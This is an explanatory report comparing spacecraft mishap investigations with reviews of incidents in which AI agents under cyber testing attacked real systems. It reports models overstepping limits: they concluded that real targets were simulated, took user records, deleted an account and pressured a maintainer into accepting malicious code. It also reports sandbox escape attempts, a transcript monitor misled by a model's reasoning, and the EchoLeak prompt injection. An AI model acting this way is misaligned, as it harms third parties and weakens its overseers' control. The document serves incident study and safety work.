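The internal research model lost its target partway through the task because the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, the model reached the real internet. It then systematically tested whether this internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did.

The model had mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. The security certificates were authentic, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. After about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Separate copies of the model took 66% of the same evidence as signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion three times out of four.

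The model mistook neighbouring machines on the network for other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped the attack. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But in replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

If every further stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance of ending the attack, the chance that the model was still going after $n$ stretches would be

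$$(1 - 0.055)^n$$

which falls to about one half after 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If the decisions are closely linked, a model that continues once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The model gave up much more readily when researchers changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty. It then stopped in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

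### Opus 4.7's untested assumption

The fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise had nearly the same name as an actual one. After some 1,800 actions without success against the practice target, the model searched more widely and found the real company's website. It correctly recognised that this target was real, but assumed that the site belonged to the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. All four runs made the same mistake about the company.

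When researchers asked at various points whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. But when they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model said every time that it did not. Without being asked, it raised the question of authorisation in 1.5% of replays.

Evidence about whether access was permitted changed Claude's behaviour far more than evidence that the site was real. In unmodified replays, Claude interacted with the real site 69% of the time. When researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate was 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions only involved reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

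### An early Opus 4.6 that tried to quit

The early version of Opus 4.6 made its target machine unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with a command meant for that, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the program running the evaluation. The model tried to give up seven more times.

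Between these attempts it looked for other ways to finish. It entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, though it never described the environment as simulated. It raised the possibility that the machines were unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of passages, all at one point in the run. Anthropic found this incident last and has studied it less closely than the others.

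### Recreating the incidents

To measure how often this behaviour occurs, Anthropic tested eight models in two simulations. One was a capture-the-flag challenge whose only solution lay outside its stated limits. The other consisted of ordinary software tasks that a model could complete only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the challenge | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
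|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the first test. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier in that test rather than part of a steady improvement. The sandbox results do show a general decline in escape attempts, although Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt one does not match its own figure for Sonnet 4.6.

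The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because a second AI model ran the challenge and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Also, in every run that ended in severe harm, the model being tested had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake.

Newer models are not always safer in such tests. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

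### The same behaviour without the misconfiguration

Another incident occurred in July, during a capture-the-flag challenge for which UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

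Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then tested what would have stopped the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary that Mythos 5 works from after a long session, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

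Anthropic's plain statement had worked better than these 16 additions, possibly because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while UK AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work, where the momentum effect would weaken them. The two teams also studied different attacks.

Five of the six other models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked after edits that led them to say, when asked, that real people would suffer. The exception, Opus 5.5, more often wrote that it might be under evaluation, which may partly explain why it attacked less often. The result also depends on how the question is worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

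The institute's work is the main outside check on Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, though it concerns a different incident. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own case and given METR wide access to the records of all four cases. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, contained no report on them as of 23 November 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, relied only on that risk report.

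### No single root cause

Anthropic names the configuration error as the proximate cause. It searched its training data for the root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find a single one.

Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation in those cases. This behaviour became rarer as training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it.

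Flawed training tasks may also have contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments during a month-long freeze in April, for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Researchers later trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did.

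The most specific lead is Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released a version trained without them because employees found that version more usable and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. The released version had also been penalised for asking unnecessary questions, so the tasks were not the only difference between the two. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of a half-finished Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

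### Where the spacecraft losses match

The false claim in the prompt resembles the assumption that Schiaparelli's saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds, since a measurement beforehand could have exposed either error. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope, just as the specification for Ariane 5's inertial unit didn't include the rocket's trajectory.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still works as an instruction if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it finds.

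Hakuto-R's rejection of correct rangefinder readings is the closest match for how Mythos 5 handled evidence. Both judged new evidence by a conclusion they had already reached, but the lander only ignored the readings, while Mythos 5 counted the date and the security scanners as further support for its error. When researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked about real-world effects, the rate at which Mythos 5 acknowledged them peaked at about 88% soon after it chose its plan and was near zero by the time it published the package.

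DART's collision avoidance system used the same faulty navigation data as its guidance system, and one of Anthropic's monitors had a similar weakness. Anthropic tested whether this monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

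Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help, however. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and tool results. Anthropic reports more success with new monitors that look specifically for attempts to leave the test environment and block them as they happen.

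Finally, the command that failed Opus 4.6 recalls Hitomi's safe mode, another way out of trouble that people had set up incorrectly.

### Where they differ

The agents' errors favoured continuing the task, whereas nothing biased Schiaparelli's software towards the attitude error that destroyed it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw none for the opposite conclusion. They judged for themselves which arguments were invalid, but ordinary confusion should have produced at least some mistakes in both directions.

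Flight code is also deterministic. Given the same sensor readings at the same moments, Mars Polar Lander's software would shut down the engines every time, so engineers could establish what it did from a single reconstruction. One run is not enough to establish how an agent behaves. Anthropic's internal research model stopped in its original run when it recognised a real company, but in replays it usually continued after recognising one. Agents can still repeat an error consistently, as when all four runs of Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong company.

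The third difference is how well a repair can be checked. Engineers could verify Mars Polar Lander's one-line fix by reading the code and running it. Nobody can read a trained model that way, and training that helps in one situation may not help in a similar one. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every run. It almost always went ahead when placed at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. Each replay covered one turn and began with another model's actions, so the results are a rough guide, but they show how uneven the effect of training can be.

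### One kind of failure or two?

The best argument for treating the agents and the spacecraft together is that the same precautions would have worked for both. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, however the models reasoned. Checking beforehand that each challenge had a reachable target and a working way to quit would have removed much of the pressure to look elsewhere. Engineers can take these steps without knowing why a component misjudges its situation, as long as they accept that it might and consider what it could then damage.

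Designers can also make spacecraft software favour continuing. Schiaparelli's rule for a failed radar check and Hitomi's unused sun sensor both reflect such choices. On this view, training gave Mythos 5 a preference for finishing that spacecraft designers write in by hand, and the model's supposed stake in finishing differs only in degree from what is built into spacecraft software.

The argument against the misreading explanation starts with a test of it. If a system fails because it has misread its situation, giving it the right information should correct its behaviour.

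| System | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | A line that makes the software use the latest readings | The false touchdown signal disappears before 40 m |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that the site forbids access | Interaction falls from 69% to 23% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target is real | It backs off in every run |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | More signs that the system is real | No clear change |
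| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | A plain statement that the machine is real | It abandons its original route |
| Mythos 5, UK AISI's incident | 16 pieces of information about the maintainer | It attacks in every run observed |

Opus 4.7 passes this test fairly well, since it had misread what it was allowed to do and mostly held back once it had better information. Mythos 5 fails because it changed what it wrote about the target and went on as before. A strict threshold for evidence does not explain this. When a navigation filter with a strict threshold accepts a reading, it changes its estimate, and the software then acts on the new estimate. In the terms used earlier, raising $p$ made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, so better information alone would not have fixed its behavior.

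Lessons from written software apply more reliably to an agent's surroundings than to the agent itself. The internal research model followed the spacecraft engineers' advice: it checked an uncertain estimate at length before acting. The check failed because the reasoning the model used to interpret the results was already biased toward continuing. A spacecraft's consistency check can run inside the flight software if it uses independent data, but an agent's check also needs something independent of the agent to judge the result, such as a firewall that blocks every address not on the exercise's list.

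## How mishap boards establish why a spacecraft was lost

The boards that investigated the losses of Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli worked in much the same order, although JPL's board had no telemetry from the descent and ESA's had some. They collected the records, built a timeline, listed the failures that could explain the loss and tested each one. They then asked why the project had not prevented the failure, and made recommendations.

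### NASA's rules for an investigation

NASA's procedure for investigating mishaps is NPR 8621.1. On NASA's list of directives, edition D runs from July 2020 to July 2025. Edition E was close to release in early 2025, according to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025).

Under edition D, a mishap is an unplanned event in which NASA's work injures someone or damages property, or in which a mission fails before completing its main task. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) gives the classes, simplified here:

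| Class | Injury | Or direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | Death or permanent total disability | $2 million or more |
| Type B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $500,000 to $2 million |
| Type C | Time off work, or one or two people in hospital | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Type D | A lesser injury that still has to go on record | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Close call | First aid at most | Under $20,000, but it could have been a mishap |

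Losing a spacecraft is normally a Type A mishap because almost any spacecraft costs more than $2 million. The Challenger and Columbia disasters are in the same class, according to *Astronomy*.

Under an earlier edition of the rules, NASA (2006), which the agency last amended in 2011, a mishap's class determines the kind of investigation that follows. The responsible manager calculates the cost, and the local safety office must agree with the figure. A project's manager therefore has some influence over how seriously NASA investigates the project's failure, although senior officials can raise the class of a highly visible event. Damage during a test doesn't count as a mishap if the right people accepted the risk in writing beforehand, but this exemption doesn't apply if the test injures anyone or damages outsiders' property.

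Under the 2006 edition, staff must notify headquarters within an hour of a serious mishap, secure the site, impound data and collect witness statements before an official appoints the board. When a spacecraft is millions of kilometres away, the evidence consists mostly of telemetry, code, test records and people's memories.

An older version, NASA (2000), told staff to gather witness statements "as soon as possible". Under the 2006 edition, formal interviews come later, and the interviewer begins each one by reading the witness a set statement. NASA also forbids anyone to use a safety investigation to justify disciplinary action, and leaves questions of legal liability to other inquiries. This protection is useful because people may hide their mistakes if they expect punishment, and a mistake can reveal a flaw. The flaw in Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, came to light after an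 engineer pressed a test button too early.

The board's report has separate sections for facts, analysis, findings and recommendations, and can include a minority report from members who disagree. The agency then draws up a corrective action plan, which officials must approve, carry out and formally close.

### Grading causes without telemetry

JPL's board had no data from the lander's descent, so it was not expected to find a probable cause. It split into seven teams, each covering one engineering area. Through January and February 2000, the teams questioned the project's engineers and read design and test records. The board identified 33 ways the lander could have failed.

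It graded each one by asking whether the design and testing had been robust, and whether the equipment had worked on the way to Mars:

| | Robust design and testing | Fragile design or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Worked during the flight to Mars | Implausible | Plausible but unsupported |
| Not shown to work during the flight | Plausible but unsupported | Plausible |

The board judged only two of the 33 implausible. It classed another 24 as plausible but unsupported, meaning that it could not rule them out but the evidence pointed against them. Landing failures are hard to call implausible by this method because a spacecraft can't test its parachute or unfold its legs on the way.

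The remaining seven were graded plausible, but the grade did not measure probability. In one, the parachute or the protective shell above the lander came down on top of it, which had about a 1% chance in simulations. In another, the engines shut down early, which the board thought almost certain to happen if the lander got that far. The shutdown stood out because engineers could reproduce the false signal on the ground.

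The words "if the lander got that far" matter a great deal. Let $q$ be the chance that something else destroyed the lander before it reached 40 metres, and $s$ the chance of a false shutdown at that height. Ignoring later failures, the chance that the shutdown caused the loss is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,s}{q + (1-q)\,s}$$

The leg tests suggest that $s$ is roughly seven in eight. With that value, the probability that the shutdown caused the loss is 89% if $q$ was 10%, 67% if $q$ was 30%, and slightly under 50% if $q$ was 50%. JPL's board never estimated $q$, so its confidence depended partly on a judgement that the rest of the landing system had probably worked.

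This judgement is harder because two small probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander, called Deep Space 2, were never heard from either. They were to hit the ground about 60 km from the landing site, and a false signal from the lander's legs cannot explain their loss. A failure of the lander to separate from the cruise stage, which carried all three spacecraft to Mars, could explain all three losses. JPL's board examined this possibility closely and graded it plausible but unsupported, because the separation circuits and software had passed their tests.

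The board found four plausible causes for the loss of the probes but no probable one. A separate NASA team under Thomas Young concluded in its *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) that the probes were inadequately tested and not ready for launch. If so, their failure on the same day as the lander is less of a coincidence.

### Following a fault tree with telemetry

A fault tree starts with a known event and branches into everything that could have caused it. Telemetry let ESA's board start well down the chain, at the moment when Schiaparelli's IMU reported that it had reached its limit. In simplified form, the tree looked like this:

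```
IMU reported saturation
├── The IMU malfunctioned
│   ├── Violent motion upset its readings
│   └── A component inside it failed
└── The lander really was rotating that fast
    ├── Something on the lander had broken
    └── Nothing had broken
        ├── Speed different from the estimate
        ├── Larger angle to the airflow
        └── Extra turning forces from the parachute
```

The board under Tolker-Nielsen ruled out the first main branch with bench tests and by comparing the IMU's gyroscopes with its accelerometers. An instrument mounted at a distance $r$ from the centre of a rotating body feels an acceleration of

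$$a = \omega^2 r$$

where $\omega$ is the rotation rate in radians per second. The IMU's limit of 187.5 degrees per second is about 3.27 radians per second. If the IMU was half a metre from the centre, an assumed figure, its accelerometers should have registered about 5.3 m/s² from the rotation alone. Had the gyroscopes invented the rotation, this acceleration would have been missing. Both kinds of sensor were in the same unit, so a fault common to both was conceivable, but it would have had to produce matching errors.

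For the next branch, the main contractor searched its records for known defects and approved departures from the specification. A team of ESA quality specialists repeated the search independently. Neither found anything that could explain the motion. A defect can exist without a record, so the board concluded only that a broken part was "most likely" not responsible.

That left natural motion, for which the board listed 12 possible contributors. Four seemed important: wind, the pulsing of the canopy, its sideways movement and uneven inflation. Running ESA's simulator again would have repeated the same mistake about the parachute, so the board relied on the separate model used by JPL and NASA's Langley Research Center. Wind tunnel tests and earlier NASA flights supported that model's results.

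Before the parachute opened, Schiaparelli's spin about its long axis unexpectedly rose from 16 to 18 degrees per second and then dropped to 12. The board judged that this was unrelated to the saturation and did not investigate its cause in depth. It suspected that thermal blankets had broken up unevenly, because Opportunity had undergone a similar change in spin and the rover later found blanket remains on its discarded heat shield.

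### Who investigated, and what they published

JPL's deputy director appointed the board that investigated the loss of JPL's lander. Of its 15 members, seven worked at JPL and an eighth had retired from JPL. Another member had retired from Lockheed Martin, which built the lander. The board's two consultants had both been closely involved in developing the lander.

The people who built a spacecraft often know it best, so an inquiry without them might miss a great deal. But they may be slow to suspect their own decisions or their colleagues'. JPL's board did criticise its own laboratory, writing that JPL's line managers had played essentially no part in the project, though nobody can tell from its report whether outsiders would have been harsher.

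ESA's member states and director general asked for an independent inquiry and encouraged NASA to take part. The board had 11 members. The chair was ESA's inspector general, the secretary also worked for ESA, and three other members had retired from it. The rest came from the French and German space agencies, universities in Rome and Stuttgart, and JPL. None came from Thales Alenia Space, the main contractor, so the board was more independent of the builders than of ESA.

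ESA's board issued its full report in April 2017 and a shorter public version a month later. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the shorter version was for readers outside a Technical Assistance Agreement, a contract that American export rules require when engineers share certain technical knowledge with foreigners. The public version does not list what the board removed. It cites reference document 23 but has no list of references, so at least the sources are missing.

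For other losses, including those of DART and Hakuto-R, the public has only a summary of the investigation. Outsiders can check whether the summary is consistent, but not whether investigators dismissed a better explanation.

### From the code to the budget

A fault tree can show why a spacecraft crashed, but not why its builders tested it too little. After losing Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 probes within ten weeks, NASA's administrator asked Young's team to look at the whole Mars programme. The team held reviews at NASA headquarters, JPL and Lockheed Martin, and compared the three failed missions with three successes:

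| Mission | Result | Project manager | Margins for cost, schedule and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Mars Pathfinder | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Deep Space 1 | Success | Inexperienced, with senior help | Inadequate until NASA relaxed the requirements |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Loss | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
| Mars Polar Lander | Loss | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
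| Deep Space 2 | Loss | Inexperienced | Inadequate |

The pattern is striking, but the sample is small. JPL ran Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander as one project, so the table compares only five projects, two of which failed. There are ten ways to choose two projects from five, so a characteristic that exactly two projects shared by chance would match the failures perfectly one time in ten. A team that considered ten unrelated characteristics of this kind could expect one perfect match by luck.

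Deep Space 1 helps explain the pattern. Like the missions that failed, it had an inexperienced manager and too little margin, but senior JPL managers stepped in and its launch was delayed by several months. The Mars missions could not delay their launches in this way because their launch windows were fixed.

The team also had direct evidence about funding. In 1999 dollars, Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop. The project that built the lost orbiter and lander spent about $190 million on two spacecraft with roughly three times as much science. NASA's team concluded that the project was underfunded by at least 30%, though its summary doesn't show how it reached that figure. If that 30% is a share of the budget the project needed, that budget was at least $270 million.

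The team then asked why nobody had objected. Headquarters sent JPL its objectives and limits, and JPL's managers took them as orders and believed that costs could not increase. JPL responded with enthusiasm for the programme instead of explaining the risks frankly, and headquarters took this as agreement.

Young had retired from Lockheed Martin, and Casani, who chaired JPL's own board, was one of the team's consultants. The team nevertheless blamed all three organisations, and cited an "aggressive proposal" from Lockheed Martin as one reason money was short.

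### Starliner: a mishap 20 months later

NASA's report on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner, published in February 2026, also identified organisational causes, but in a different way. Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 for a planned flight of 8 to 14 days and lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the International Space Station. The crew regained control and docked. NASA later brought the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

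SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* noted that the investigation began in February 2025, just after a new administration took office. Investigators finished their report that November. NASA released it on 19 February 2026, with redactions agreed with Boeing, and only then declared the flight a Type A mishap, citing the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage. NASA had known about the loss of manoeuvrability since the day it happened, so missing information alone cannot explain why the decision took 20 months.

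The report found a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural problems. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. NASA accepted the report as final while engineers were still investigating the technical root cause of the thruster failures.

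Documents and interviews can show that managers wanted to keep Boeing in the programme, but it is much harder to show that this wish changed a particular decision. NASA still decided against flying the astronauts home on Starliner. The capsule had another propulsion failure on the way back and no thruster backup during re-entry, according to Space.com's *We almost did have a really terrible day*. A change of leadership may also make an inquiry more or less reliable, since new officials have less reason to defend their predecessors' choices and more reason to blame them.

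### Where an inquiry stops

Investigators can keep asking why, and each answer leads to another question. For Mars Polar Lander, the two inquiries of 2000 together give a chain like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lander crash? | Its engines probably stopped at 40 m | Code and ground tests, no flight data |
| Why did they stop? | The software had stored a false touchdown signal | Code, and tests that reproduce the fault |
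| Why did testing miss this? | Technicians did not repeat the leg test after correcting the wiring | Test records |
| Why did nobody insist on it? | Too few people were checking one another's work | Staffing and overtime records, and the board's opinion of their effect |
| Why were there so few people? | The project had too little money | Costs of other missions |
| Why did the budget stay so low? | JPL thought it was fixed, and headquarters thought JPL agreed | Discussions with the people involved |

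The evidence for organizational causes is weaker than the evidence for software faults, because investigators can rerun the code but can't rerun the project with more staff. JPL's board had records showing that many developers worked 60 hours a week and a few worked 80, but it offered only an "assessment" that this led to a breakdown in communication.

What gets repaired also depends on where investigators stop. If they stop at the code, the result is a one-line correction that would not help a lander with a different bug. JPL's board stopped at staffing, so it recommended that nobody work more than 60 hours a week for over eight weeks without a senior manager's approval. Young's team went further up and asked for one person at headquarters to be in charge of all Mars requirements and funds. But a cause such as "too little money" applies to many projects, including some that succeed, so it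 gives engineers little idea of what to check.

Stopping too early can be worse, as with the first inquiries into Starliner's thrusters, which never reached the proximate cause.

### Whether the reports prevent repeats

JPL published its findings on Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 November 1999, 22 days before Mars Polar Lander was lost. The report made recommendations in 13 areas, 12 of them relevant to the lander, and a special team tracked whether the lander's project had dealt with them. JPL's separate expert review listed the failure that probably destroyed the lander, but did not lead to a fix.

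In this case, people acted on an investigation, but the spacecraft was still lost. JPL's board found a similar weakness in the project's earlier design reviews. Reviewers had raised the right concerns, and the project had formally closed every one before launch, usually by accepting Lockheed Martin's answer without an independent technical check. Some of those answers did not solve the problem. The board recommended sending each answer back to the person who had raised the concern, who could object but not veto the decision.

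Lessons can also fail to reach other organisations. The same report described a flaw in Mars Polar Lander's software that would make the lander try to land without its radar if the radar's velocity reading disagreed in certain ways with the software's own estimate. The board thought such a landing was extremely unlikely to succeed. Hakuto-R crashed 23 years later after its software rejected readings from a working rangefinder. Nobody has shown that ispace's engineers knew of the earlier warning, or that knowing of it would have changed their design.

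The lander planned for 2001 is the best evidence that an investigation prevented a repeat. Its touchdown software had the same flaw until engineers corrected it. NASA cancelled that mission, but the spacecraft later flew as Phoenix and landed safely in 2008. The flaw was found by accident, so the board deserves only part of the credit, for working out what the flaw would do and telling the next project to fix it.

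Both inquiries of 2000 also criticised the lack of telemetry from the descent. NASA's later Mars landers have transmitted on the way down, so a board would have data to examine after a crash. ESA's recommendations have not yet been tested in a landing, because the rover mission that was due to use them in 2020 has not flown.

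## What an AI agent incident review can take from mishap investigation

A mishap board starts with a known loss, but an AI company may first have to discover that something happened. In July 2026, Anthropic contacted the three organisations whose systems its Claude models had broken into during tests. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

### Finding the incidents

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to search the transcripts and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while collecting records for METR's independent review.

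The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many, including training tasks and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, identified the same four incidents and found no others as severe.

Finding the four known cases again is only weak evidence that the search was thorough. If it catches each serious incident with an independent chance $r$, it finds all four with a chance of $r^4$. Setting this to 5% gives

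$$r = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

so a search that missed half of all such incidents could still plausibly have found these four. Anthropic also knew about all four when it ran the larger search. Planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search caught would measure its reliability better.

### Three kinds of factor

Public databases contain little that investigators can use. For example, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. It lists the models' task as "Event/anomaly detection", although they were attempting hacking exercises.

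Ezell and colleagues proposed a more detailed framework, drawing on methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a pilot's error back to supervision and management. It sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** are part of the agent before it receives a task. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.
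- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has a mind.

Cognitive errors are the factor closest to the harm, and the other factors help explain why they occur. So "the model misread the result" is a poor place to end an inquiry, just as "the pilot made a mistake" is.

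EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email containing hidden instructions make the assistant disclose private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify three likely factors: weak filtering, a malicious email in the inbox, and a model that obeyed it. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, and these two failures may need different repairs.

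To test such explanations, investigators need three kinds of record:

| Record | What it includes | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, tool results, written reasoning, actions, and what went into and out of the scaffolding | All three kinds of factor |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, exact model version, settings, a way to rerun the model | System factors, and the others through reruns |
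| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

Companies may delete these records before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where agents handle money or have access to accounts. Anthropic was able to find the January incident about seven months later only because it still had the transcripts of its own tests.

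### An invented incident

Suppose a theatre uses an AI agent for refunds. It has two performances on Saturday and cancels the matinee.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 11:00 | The agent's developer changes the scaffolding to cut tool results to 4,000 characters |
| Friday 16:02 | The manager asks the agent to "refund everyone for Saturday's cancelled show" |
| Friday 16:03 | The booking tool returns details of Saturday's performances |
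| Friday 16:04 | The agent writes that Saturday has only one performance, so this must be the cancelled one |
| Friday 16:06 to 16:19 | The agent refunds 180 tickets for the evening performance |
| Friday 18:40 | A customer asks why she has received a refund |
| Friday 18:55 | The manager suspends the agent and asks the developer to keep its logs |

The customer's question shows only that the agent refunded the wrong people. The reviewers list four possible causes and what would count against each:

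| Possible cause | Kind of factor | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous | Contextual | The booking system lists exactly one cancelled show |
| The booking tool sent incomplete data | Contextual | The tool's own log contains both performances |
| The scaffolding cut off the matinee | System | The model's input contains both performances |
| The model had both performances and chose wrongly | Cognitive | The model's input contains only one |

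The tool's log contains a 5,200-character result that lists the evening performance first and the cancelled matinee second. The model received only the first 4,000 characters, which end before the matinee. Only the scaffolding explanation fits this evidence.

The agent might have made the same mistake with the full text, for instance by choosing whichever performance came first. The reviewers therefore make a claim they can test, that the agent would have refunded the matinee if it had seen the full text. They rerun the agent from 16:03, 40 times with the shortened text and 40 times with the full text, using a copy of the payment tool that moves no money. If the agent refunds the wrong performance about as often in both sets, they have to reject their explanation.

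Suppose it does so in 36 runs with the shortened text and 4 with the full text, or 90% and 10%. Even if the agent would have failed with either text in 10% of cases, the shortening made the difference in at least

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 89\%$$

of the failures with shortened text, provided that the reruns resemble Friday's event. With 40 runs in each set, either rate could be off by about ten percentage points.

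The agent's four failures with the full text indicate a second weakness that repairing the scaffolding would not fix. The reviewers could also test that repair by adding a note to the shortened text that some of it is missing, then counting how often the agent asks for the rest.

To find the root causes, reviewers would check whether anyone had tested Tuesday's change with long results and ask why the agent could refund 180 tickets without approval.

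### Five methods and their limits

Anthropic used five methods to investigate the Claude incidents. Its researchers first read each model's written reasoning alongside its actions. This shows what evidence the model mentioned and when, but a model doesn't write down everything that influences it, so a doubt missing from the text may still have affected what it did.

They also questioned the model by cutting a transcript at a chosen action, inserting a question as if someone had interrupted the run, and collecting the model's answers. The wording mattered a great deal, and "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a direct question about whether the internet was real. Unlike a human witness, who may remember something that was never recorded, a copy of the model has only the transcript, so its answer is a new interpretation of the same text.

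Resampling from an edited transcript tests causes more directly. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool results, which, like the edited evidence, may not match what the real systems would have returned. A rerun also includes the model's earlier actions, and harmful ones may make it more likely to continue. Resampling can therefore show what would have changed the next few steps, but not how often a model would reach that point from the start.

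Showing one tool result at a time to separate copies of a model tests whether the model can recognise the evidence at all, but it also removes relevant context, such as the prompt. The choice of evidence also affects comparisons between models. The researchers used the whole run for Mythos 5, but for the internal research model they used only the period when it was considering whether the internet was real.

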